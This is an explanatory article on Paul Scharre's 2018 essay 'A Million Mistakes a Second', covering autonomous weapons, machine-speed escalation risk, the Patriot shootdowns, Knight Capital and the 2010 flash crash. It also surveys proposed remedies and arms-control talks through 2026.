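# Paul Scharre's "A Million Mistakes a Second": flash war and conflict at machine speed

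## What is the essay and what does it claim?

"A Million Mistakes a Second" is an essay by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre on the danger of letting machines set the pace of war. *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine of international affairs, published it in September 2018 in its Fall issue. Scharre argues that militaries' competition to react faster than one another could push people out of combat decisions. The automated systems left in charge could then escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening. He calls that outcome a flash war, after the flash crashes that automated trading has helped to cause on stock markets. Early in the essay, he writes, "Flash crashes are bad enough; a flash war would be downright disastrous."

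The Fall issue was about the future of war. Jonathan Tepperman (2018), the magazine's editor in chief, introduced it with the story of how the Vatican condemned the crossbow in 1139, and grouped Scharre's piece with Tarah Wheeler's on cyberwar and the political scientist Michael Horowitz's on artificial intelligence.

Scharre's interest in the subject began when he was a soldier in Iraq in 2007. His Army Ranger unit came across a roadside bomb, and the bomb squad sent a small robot instead of the technician in a heavy suit he had expected. "The light bulb went on in my head", he told TIME. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Army of None*, and led the working group there that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),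 a Washington think tank, where he ran the technology programme when the essay came out. He does not oppose military AI as such, and his second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, is about how the United States can stay ahead of China in the field. He admits that his worry about accidents is a minority view among national security people.

The essay condenses parts of Scharre's first book, *Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, which W. W. Norton published that spring. According to the table of contents on Barnes & Noble's website, one part of the book is titled "Flash War" and has chapters on an arms race in speed, autonomy in cyberspace and "the rise of intelligent machines". Later chapters cover stability between states, teams of humans and machines, and the mixed record of arms control. The essay also retells some of the book's stories, including one about the firm Knight Capital's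 runaway trading software, which AI and Faith quotes at length in a review of the book.

### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that Scharre's group drafted. The Pentagon calls a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target and the missile only has to reach it. The Israeli Harpy drone is an autonomous weapon, and its operator can launch it without knowing where any enemy radar is. A Harpy can search over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours and attack the radars it finds, Scharre explained in a May 2018 talk, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018).

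The human-supervised autonomous weapon falls between these two. A person watches it in real time and can stop it. The usual example is Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that protects US Navy warships against aircraft and incoming missiles. The security scholar Michael Klare (2018), in a review of *Army of None*, describes an Aegis mode called "auto-special", in which the system launches missiles by itself at whatever it has identified as a hostile plane or missile, and the crew's role is to abort a strike if something looks wrong. Navies want such a mode to defend against saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires so many missiles at once that a crew cannot deal with them one by one. The mode is meant for war, and Scharre told the Carnegie audience that crews do not sail with weapons on full automatic in peacetime.

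The 2012 directive allowed commanders to use supervised autonomous weapons to defend a crewed ship or base against saturation attacks, or attacks that left too little time for people to respond, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. Two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve nearly any other lethal use of an autonomous weapon before development began and again before troops received the weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank. It also excludes cyber systems, a considerable gap because Scharre thinks the danger of a flash war is greatest in cyberspace.

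These categories have survived with small changes. A 2023 revision uses "operator-supervised" where the original had "human-supervised", as the definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows. But the lines between the categories are blurry in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive says an operator still makes the final call on each target, so a drone that could be autonomous is used as a semi-autonomous one. Horowitz, who wrote for the same issue of *Foreign Policy* as Scharre and later worked on this policy at the Pentagon, now argues with Lauren Kahn that autonomy is a matter of degree.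 Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), notes that negotiators in Geneva have only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons and have yet to define them.

Scharre's argument depends less on the exact border than on how much time a supervisor has to see that something has gone wrong and stop the weapon. At machine speed, meaning a pace of sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to take part in each decision, the supervisor can still stop the weapon in principle but may not have time to do so.

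### The argument in five steps

Scharre's case runs like this:

1. Speed wins fights, so every military wants to react sooner than its enemy.
2. Rivalry spreads automation, because a side that keeps people in every decision fears losing to a side that does not.
3. Automated systems are brittle. They fail badly in situations for which nobody designed or trained them.
4. When the systems of two rivals meet, nobody can predict how they will interact.
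5. Markets have circuit breakers to halt a runaway interaction, and battlefields have none.

The idea that speed is an advantage in war is old, and Scharre quotes Sun Tzu on it. Modern officers tend to express it through the OODA loop, a model of combat devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Each side must observe, orient, decide and act, and the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage because its opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed. A computer can complete the cycle far faster than a staff officer.

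Some Chinese military writers take this idea further and describe a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. Elsa Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report with a preface by Scharre, traces the idea to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Past that point, on Kania's reading, commanders would keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual combat decisions. Kania cautions that the Chinese military had no formal AI strategy at the time and that its officers probably disagreed among themselves. Scharre is also cautious, writing only that Chinese academics have "speculated" about a singularity. The term shows that people in both China and the United States had noticed the same pressure to automate combat decisions, but it is poor evidence that Beijing had decided to do so.

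A general wish for speed can turn into a race because each side's choice makes sense given what it expects of the other, though both may end up with less control than either wanted. As Klare reports, Scharre observes in the book that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that somebody else will, and calls this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy". He had heard senior officials reason this way. In the Carnegie talk, he described the position of Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017, and General Paul Selva, the second-ranking officer in the US military. They held that people would stay in control for now, but that if competitors gained speed by removing human control, the United States might have to think about how to respond.

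Scharre's own history of these weapons, though, shows a less steady move towards automation than the second step suggests. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly over the horizon and search for Soviet ships by itself. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. One reason officers gave Scharre was that a ship carries few missiles, and a captain who does not know where the enemy is has little reason to use one. The X-47B, an experimental drone that landed on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, might have led to a stealthy combat aircraft, but the Navy chose to develop a tanker instead because, Scharre said, naval aviators did not want the competition. He told the Carnegie Council audience that slow Pentagon procurement was the biggest advantage for anyone who wanted more time to think. Cost, habit and professional pride can therefore slow the automation that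 rivalry encourages, at least in peacetime. Scharre expects these restraints to weaken, partly because a drone that finds nothing can come home, which removes the objection to the old Tomahawk.

Brittleness is a fault within a single system. The first time F-22 fighters flew across the International Date Line, the change of date knocked out most of their computers, and they got back only by staying close to a tanker aircraft. The software failed without any attack, because its programmers had overlooked the date change. The essay uses a deadlier military example, the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

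Unpredictable interaction between systems is a separate problem that testing does less to solve. Two systems can each work as their designers intended and still produce a result that neither side wants, because neither designer has seen the other's code. Scharre pointed out in the talk that trading firms do not show their algorithms to competitors, and militaries have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

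The essay compares war at machine speed to financial markets. A flash crash is a sudden, deep fall in market prices within minutes, driven partly by automated trading. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast. These work because an exchange can stop all its traders at once. "There is no referee to call time-out in war," Scharre said at the Carnegie Council. Much of the argument depends on this point, because if rivals at war had a dependable way to pause, brittle machines and odd interactions would still kill people, but the damage from any one mistake would be limited.

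Security scholars have an older term, inadvertent escalation, for a conflict that grows wider or more violent though no government intended it. A flash war would be a very fast case. Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Automation could weaken that stability even if no flash war ever happened, because a government that expects to have no time to react once shooting starts has a reason to shoot early.

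### The debate in 2018

Scharre reports that, when he wrote, at least 30 countries had human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, bases and vehicles. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that decides by consensus. He adds that more than 25 governments backed a ban, none of them a major military power.

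The figure of 30 also appears in the talk and on the think tank CNAS's page for *Army of None* (2018), but these all go back to Scharre, so they don't independently confirm it. The figure covers weapons like Aegis and Patriot, many of them decades old, which do a narrow job under human supervision. It shows that militaries will let a machine fire when missiles arrive too fast for a crew to respond, but not that weapons like the Harpy, which hunt over a wide area without supervision, had spread in the same way. Israel had transferred the Harpy to Turkey, China, India and South Korea, and China had reportedly copied it, but Scharre told his audience that wider proliferation had not yet happened.

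Diplomacy was slow. Scharre estimated in May 2018 that delegates had spent a total of about five weeks discussing autonomous weapons, and it took the first year just to persuade everyone that the talks were not about existing drones. Meanwhile, Russia had built the Uran-9, a small robotic tank with a heavy machine gun and rockets, and Russian officials talked of future units made up entirely of robots and capable of independent operations. Scharre conceded that it was not entirely clear what they meant by that.

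### What Scharre leaves out

In the essay, Scharre gives no probability of a flash war and no date by which one might become possible. He also doesn't work through a scenario from a first malfunction to an exchange of fire between named countries. He had come a little closer to doing so at the Carnegie Council. China had once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and later returned it. If a Chinese robot did the seizing next time, he said, and the American drone had instructions to shoot at anything that tried, the two machines might end up firing at each other. But he thought a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because ships and vehicles move slowly enough for people to begin to react. He saw cyberspace as different because programs there can interact in milliseconds. That is a large qualification from the man who popularised the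 idea, and it fits poorly with the essay's opening sentence, which groups drones, missiles and cyberweapons together.

The essay also leaves out nuclear command, which the book covers, beginning with the night in 1983 when a Soviet officer correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In his review, Klare identifies two nuclear dangers as especially relevant. Leaders might give machines more authority over a launch, and AI might help drones find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on to strike back, which would make its rivals look ready to strike first. In the essay, Scharre worries about conventional and cyber forces and does not discuss how a flash war between nuclear powers might escalate to nuclear use.

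The essay is about machines that carry out their programmers' instructions, but too quickly and in circumstances the programmers did not foresee. It is not about AI that pursues its own goals. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) draw a similar distinction. They argue that the debate over autonomous weapons and the debate over the safety of the most advanced AI models concern different problems, and that a weapon in the field needs narrow, well-bounded software more than the broad abilities of a large language model. Two fairly simple programs would be enough for a flash war if each could fire on the other before its supervisors had worked out what was going on.

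## How could fast machines turn an accident into a war?

Scharre can point to real cases in which automated systems failed badly, and to one, the flash crash of 2010, in which they triggered one another's actions. He has no example of a clash between machines that grew into a war between governments.

### Why a military would let go

Scharre gives the example of a stealth drone over enemy territory. Its remote pilot controls it by radio, which the enemy can jam. Planners can tell the drone to turn back when that happens, or to strike only fixed targets, such as runways, whose coordinates they knew before take-off. Neither instruction lets the drone hit a mobile missile launcher, which may have moved since it was last photographed. To do that, the drone must find the launcher and decide to attack by itself. A commander who wants a person to make that decision has to give up the target if the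 radio is jammed.

This pressure exists even if the machine chooses targets less well than a person would. Scharre repeats a question from Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense: what should the United States do if its competitors field "Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly? If the first accurate shot ends a fight, a machine that fires within a second and is right four times in five will win about four fights in five against a crew that needs ten seconds and is never wrong. The machine's mistakes may harm people on an airliner or an allied pilot rather than the side that gained the speed. A military could therefore adopt a machine it knows has poor judgment.

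This reasoning holds only when most of what the machine detects is hostile. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, firing a few seconds sooner gains little and can kill friendly forces, as the US Army learned in Iraq in 2003.

### When the machine is wrong

Armies teach soldiers to follow the commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, so that a lieutenant can depart from the wording when the situation changes and still do what the commander wanted. Software can follow only the wording of its instructions. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, an earlier CNAS report, Scharre (2016) says that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do and correct it when it does something else. The damage a failing system can cause depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it.

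The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can notice a fault and stop firing. An autonomous weapon with the same fault might keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software might be making the same mistake. Scharre calls the worst case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He acknowledges that people also make terrible mistakes in war.

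Knight Capital shows how much damage a fault can do while nobody corrects it. Knight was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software ran out of control for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the SEC, the American stock market regulator, traces the loss to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once activated it, so incoming customer orders restarted it. The routine should have stopped once it had filled each order, but in 2005 programmers had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

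Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched an enormous position build up on a monitoring tool that could not stop the orders. Scharre writes in *Army of None*, in a passage quoted by AI and Faith, that the developers had neglected to install a "kill switch", and the SEC's findings support this.

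The essay's title is rhetorical, and Knight's trading figures do not support it. Knight's software made four million trades in 2,700 seconds, or about 1,500 a second. It would have had to run nearly 700 times as fast to make a million mistakes a second, and one could equally say that Knight made a single mistake and its computers repeated it. Scharre's book gives a figure of $2.6 million a second, but this is the value of the shares that Knight traded, about $7 billion in all. Knight lost about $170,000 a second, or $115 a trade.

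The military cases are slower and deadlier. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal (2004). Three airmen died. Britain's inquiry into the first loss, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. Patriot's computer recognised threats partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had failed without the crew knowing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

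The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war hit allied aircraft. People launched the missile that killed the Tornado's crew, so the Patriot was not strictly an autonomous weapon. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has decades of experience with Patriot, thinks the distinction meant little in practice. In a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, he writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If Hawley is right, a military can lose human control without deciding to give it up.

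The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But the system was brittle, because its "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

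The number of flights also makes the accidents less surprising. With about 60 batteries in the field, 41,000 flights give roughly 2.5 million possible pairings of an aircraft with a battery. Suppose that each pairing carries a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken shootdown. The chance of at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000 ≈ 0.91

or 91%. The essay says there were more than 60 batteries. The US Army's own count, in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, was 54, which lowers the result only to 89%.

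Treating the pairings as independent is a simplification. Most aircraft never came near most batteries, which stood in eight countries, and an aircraft with a broken identification device is at higher risk from every battery it passes. But on the same assumptions, about 700,000 real encounters would be enough to make an accident more likely than not. Testers could easily miss a fault this rare, and a large war could still trigger it.

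To explain why a military would field such a system, Scharre cites Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who argues that bureaucracies tend to underestimate the risk of accidents with their own weapons. The Patriot record supports him. The Defense Science Board noted that the electronic identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study that traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, describes a similar reaction after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. A navy that blames the crew has less reason to check its other ships for the same fault.

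### When two machines meet

Knight's server and the Patriot batteries failed without any action by an opponent. A flash war needs two sides, and Scharre's best evidence for that part of the argument is the flash crash that hit American markets one afternoon in 2010.

On 6 May 2010, a large investor set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and hold little for long, bought some of the contracts. Other firms bought futures and sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

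All this activity raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster under its rule. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this feedback loop as the source of the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' standing orders in that market had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day.

How much blame each party deserves is still in dispute. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe, which had unsettled markets all day. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the big seller had never sent orders for immediate execution, but two economists who studied the seller's trades found that half came from such orders. Other researchers have found warning signs in the flow of orders hours before the crash.

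Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level records of every trade in the futures contract. They found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

That finding fits Scharre's argument better than a rogue algorithm would have. The fastest programs traded as they always did, and the trouble came from their interaction with an unusually large seller that sold regardless of price. But in the economic theory that Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, a crash can also happen whenever sudden selling brings more risk than dealers will take on, whether or not computers are involved. The 2010 crash therefore shows that algorithms can drive one another's trading, but leaves open how much of the fall they caused.

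An incident in the Iraq war came a little closer to a military version. FlightGlobal reports that on 25 March 2003, three days after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the aircraft had become a target. According to the Defense Science Board, the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Nobody died. A defensive system had looked like an attacker to its own side and drawn fire, but the F-16 had a pilot, so this was not one algorithm responding to another.

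An invented example shows what else a flash war would need. Two rival states, Red and Blue, each keep a drone patrol over a disputed strait. Blue has programmed its drones to jam any radar that locks on to them. Red has programmed its drones to treat close-range jamming as the start of an attack and to fire. One night a Red drone mistakes a Blue drone for something else and locks on to it with its radar. The Blue drone jams the radar, the Red drone fires, and the other Blue drones fire back, all within ten seconds. Apart from the misidentification, every drone has done what its programmers wanted.

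The two countries have lost a few drones but are not yet at war. The accident would become a war only if other forces had standing orders to retaliate automatically, or if one side's leaders decided that the attack was deliberate and hit back. Neither happens in any of Scharre's cases. Knight's problem ended when its staff stopped the software, and the Patriot shootdowns were between allies, who had no reason to suspect each other of starting a war.

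### What a market has and a war lacks

In 2010, the futures exchange's own software stopped the fall in prices. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, which runs the exchange, described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second that triggered an automatic five-second pause. According to the regulators, futures prices steadied as soon as trading resumed.

Individual shares kept falling for a while, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). Regulators later added circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price reaches the edge of a permitted band and does not move back within 15 seconds, its main exchange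 pauses trading in it for five minutes on every market.

These arrangements came under strain on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged as the market opened amid fears about the Chinese economy. Scharre correctly puts the number of trading halts that day at more than 1,200. The SEC counted 1,278, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares), according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

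The circuit breaker for the whole market never tripped, because it needed a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index and the official index fell only 5.2%. The biggest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%. The official figure was smaller probably because the index was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened, according to the SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the opening procedures and trading rules made the turmoil worse. The sell-off began with people's worries about China, so the day is weak evidence that algorithms can get out of control. It is better evidence that a circuit breaker depends on accurate information, and information in a war would be much worse.

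The lack of a referee in war may make the comparison with finance less exact, but it strengthens Scharre's warning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, James Johnson finds the prospect of something like a flash crash in cyberspace, missile defence or anti-satellite warfare "especially alarming" because no authority can enforce automatic fail-safes on rival states. Nor can anyone cancel a missile strike afterwards, as an exchange can cancel trades.

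A flash war should be much rarer than a flash crash, because opposing military systems interact less often than trading programs do. Markets exist to bring their users together, and their programs react to the same prices all day. Chilton described how traders who exploit price gaps between markets spread the disruption of 2010 within minutes. Armed forces try to keep their systems away from an enemy's, and in peacetime most of those systems never meet. As a result, militaries also get few small accidents to learn from before a large one.

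Physical distance is a harder problem for the argument, and it led Scharre himself to doubt that ships or vehicles would fight a flash war. When a weapon takes minutes or days to arrive, deciding faster gains little, and a government whose forces can survive a first strike does better to wait and check whether the alarm is real. A flash war is therefore most likely in cyber operations or among drones that are already close together.

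An accident could lead to war even if only part of the conflict happens at machine speed. A cyber exchange lasting seconds could blind the network that a nuclear power uses to watch for missiles, and its leaders might mistake the damage for the start of a first strike. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts regard any intrusion into their nuclear command systems as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy. He also quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that when speed is critical, the victim of an accident or false alarm is "under terrible pressure".

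If this reply is right, an accident could still lead to war, but through a different mechanism. Machines would start the crisis, and frightened people would escalate it over the following hours or days, with at least some chance to stop. Johnson accepts that uncertainty about an opponent's machines might make a government more cautious, but he thinks it could equally make a crisis worse. A government that suspected a malfunction would still need some reason to believe its rival's explanation.

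## What remedies does the essay offer, and what has come of them?

Scharre says much more about the danger than about what to do. He advises militaries to combine people and machines rather than replace one with the other, and to weigh automation's speed against the accidents it may cause. For governments he suggests three limited measures: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, rules for how autonomous weapons behave when they meet, and a general principle that humans should be involved in the use of lethal force. He concedes that many dangerous weapons would stay legal even if governments adopted all three.

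Scharre calls the mixed approach centaur warfighting, which means combining human and machine judgment in one decision system. The word comes from chess, where a person and a computer can play as a team. A computer might track a hundred objects in the sky while an officer considers which of them could be airliners. But the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was already nominally a team of this kind, and how well such a team works depends on how much chance the person has to disagree with the machine.

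The advice to weigh speed against the risk of accidents is also sensible, but rivalry makes it hard for one military to follow alone. That is a reason to want rules that bind both sides.

### Why not ban them all?

Scharre thinks a full ban on autonomous weapons would probably fail. In his view, weapons bans tend to succeed when people find the weapon horrific, armies get little use from it, few countries have access to it, the rule is clear, and outsiders can check who is obeying. He claims autonomous weapons meet none of these conditions.

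They fail most plainly on military usefulness. The defence analyst Tom Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in any war, so drones would need some autonomy to be effective. He thinks the two countries would probably abandon any limits they had set themselves in large-scale combat. They do no better on access. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

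Compliance with a ban is hard to check because autonomy is mostly software. An inspector looking at a drone cannot tell whether a person will choose its targets, and the drone's owner could comply for years and then load different code on the first day of a war.

A ban on machines that hunt people would be easier to state clearly than a ban on autonomy in general, but its drafters would still have to decide whether it covers a weapon that attacks a truck and kills the driver.

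Scharre's claim is weakest on horror, because it is hard to maintain that nobody finds these weapons especially objectionable. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "a moral red line that we cannot cross" and that better technology cannot fix the problem. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), though voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

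Stop Killer Robots is campaigning for a treaty. Its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* describes the aim as new international law "to ensure human control over force", which would place a duty on the people who use weapons as well as a limit on the weapons. Campaigners see the spread of cheap autonomous weapons as a reason to hurry, since a treaty will be harder to get once every army has them. Hinds adds that the law holds a commander responsible for an attack and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

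The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines helps the campaigners' case. Most countries gave up mines even though many armies had found them useful and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that Scharre is right that usefulness matters, at least where a government feels in danger.

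The two sides also have partly different worries. The campaign's arguments are mainly about civilians and responsibility, so a treaty that fully addressed them might do little to prevent a flash war between two navies' drones over an empty stretch of sea.

Scharre developed his position on arms control further in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 CNAS report written with Megan Lamberth. They argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that agreements on particular uses may be possible. They ask whether states would want a given limit and whether they could make it work. Whether states would want it depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. These criteria favour narrow rules like the three in the essay.

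### Rules for machines that meet

The rule on interactions bears most directly on flash war, and Scharre has developed it furthest. He and Horowitz propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near one another.

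The new agreement would do the same for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. Governments could also tell one another about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult when questions came up, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and barring them from some areas. All of these are confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals but stop short of arms limits.

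Marking drones helps only if militaries have a reason to be honest, since a military can paint whatever it likes on its drones. Closing areas to drones is most useful where two countries claim the same territory, but a country that withdraws its drones may look like it is giving up its claim.

The main attraction of an incidents agreement is that it would regulate conduct, which rivals can observe even though nobody will show them the code inside a drone. Shugart accepts that rivals could verify everyday behaviour, such as a drone's speed, position and distance from a ship. But he says they could not readily verify its emergency rules of engagement, including whether it will use lethal force if attacked. A Chinese captain might therefore watch an American drone keep a safe distance for a year and still not know what it would do if somebody shot at it, which is the behaviour that matters for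 a flash war.

Such agreements have a respectable but mixed record. The 1972 agreement reduced collisions and near-collisions, though Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships aside in the 1980s. The United States and China have signed similar agreements, but dangerous encounters between their forces have continued. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension on their border, but their troops still fought there in 2020, and soldiers on both sides died. Shugart thinks the agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of firearms. Machines would have a less lethal way to fight only if their designers had provided one.

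No state has taken up the incidents agreement. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) still discusses it only as a possibility. Few people have worked on it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the idea and a workshop on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems. One participant believed that people had spent more hours thinking about the subject that day than in all the time before.

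The closest step to official action came in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel might become the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre wanted, but it does not include the rules of the road they also wanted.

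### How much human involvement?

The United States had a version of Scharre's third rule before he wrote the essay. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 revision kept the phrase. "Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. For example, an officer who launches a weapon that will search for targets for two hours has exercised some judgment, though not about any particular target.

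The revised directive was still the basis of American policy in 2026, when Just Security published its case against rewriting the definitions. But the Pentagon can change the directive, which is its own policy, and the directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which is also when the pressure for speed is greatest. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The directive will therefore govern more weapons.

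Congress may put some limits into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository is a modest but useful measure because it would help the Pentagon learn from small accidents before a large one happens.

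Abroad, the United States has promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles it launched in 2023. Horowitz counts 60 countries that endorse it, while CNAS (2026) counts 54 besides the United States. The principles mostly cover how a country manages its own systems, and contain little about what should happen when two rivals' systems interact.

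Support for even this kind of text has weakened. In 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul at one of a separate series of summits on military AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor. The United States and China did not sign it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, although it was not binding. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told the newspaper that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

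Washington and Beijing have made a little more progress with each other. China did not sign the Seoul blueprint, which included a pledge of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported. Two months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification and does not cover the warning systems that would inform such a decision.

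In November 2026 Trump and Xi went further, agreeing in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement is the closest the two countries have come to Scharre's principle. The limit to major decisions may matter a lot, since a flash war could begin with something as minor as one drone jamming another's radar.

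### Geneva, November 2026

The widest attempt to limit the weapons themselves has been at the CCW, whose review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within a year. The Peruvian ambassador in charge of the issue proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Stanciuc reports that EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey as resisting, while France and Germany sought a middle position.

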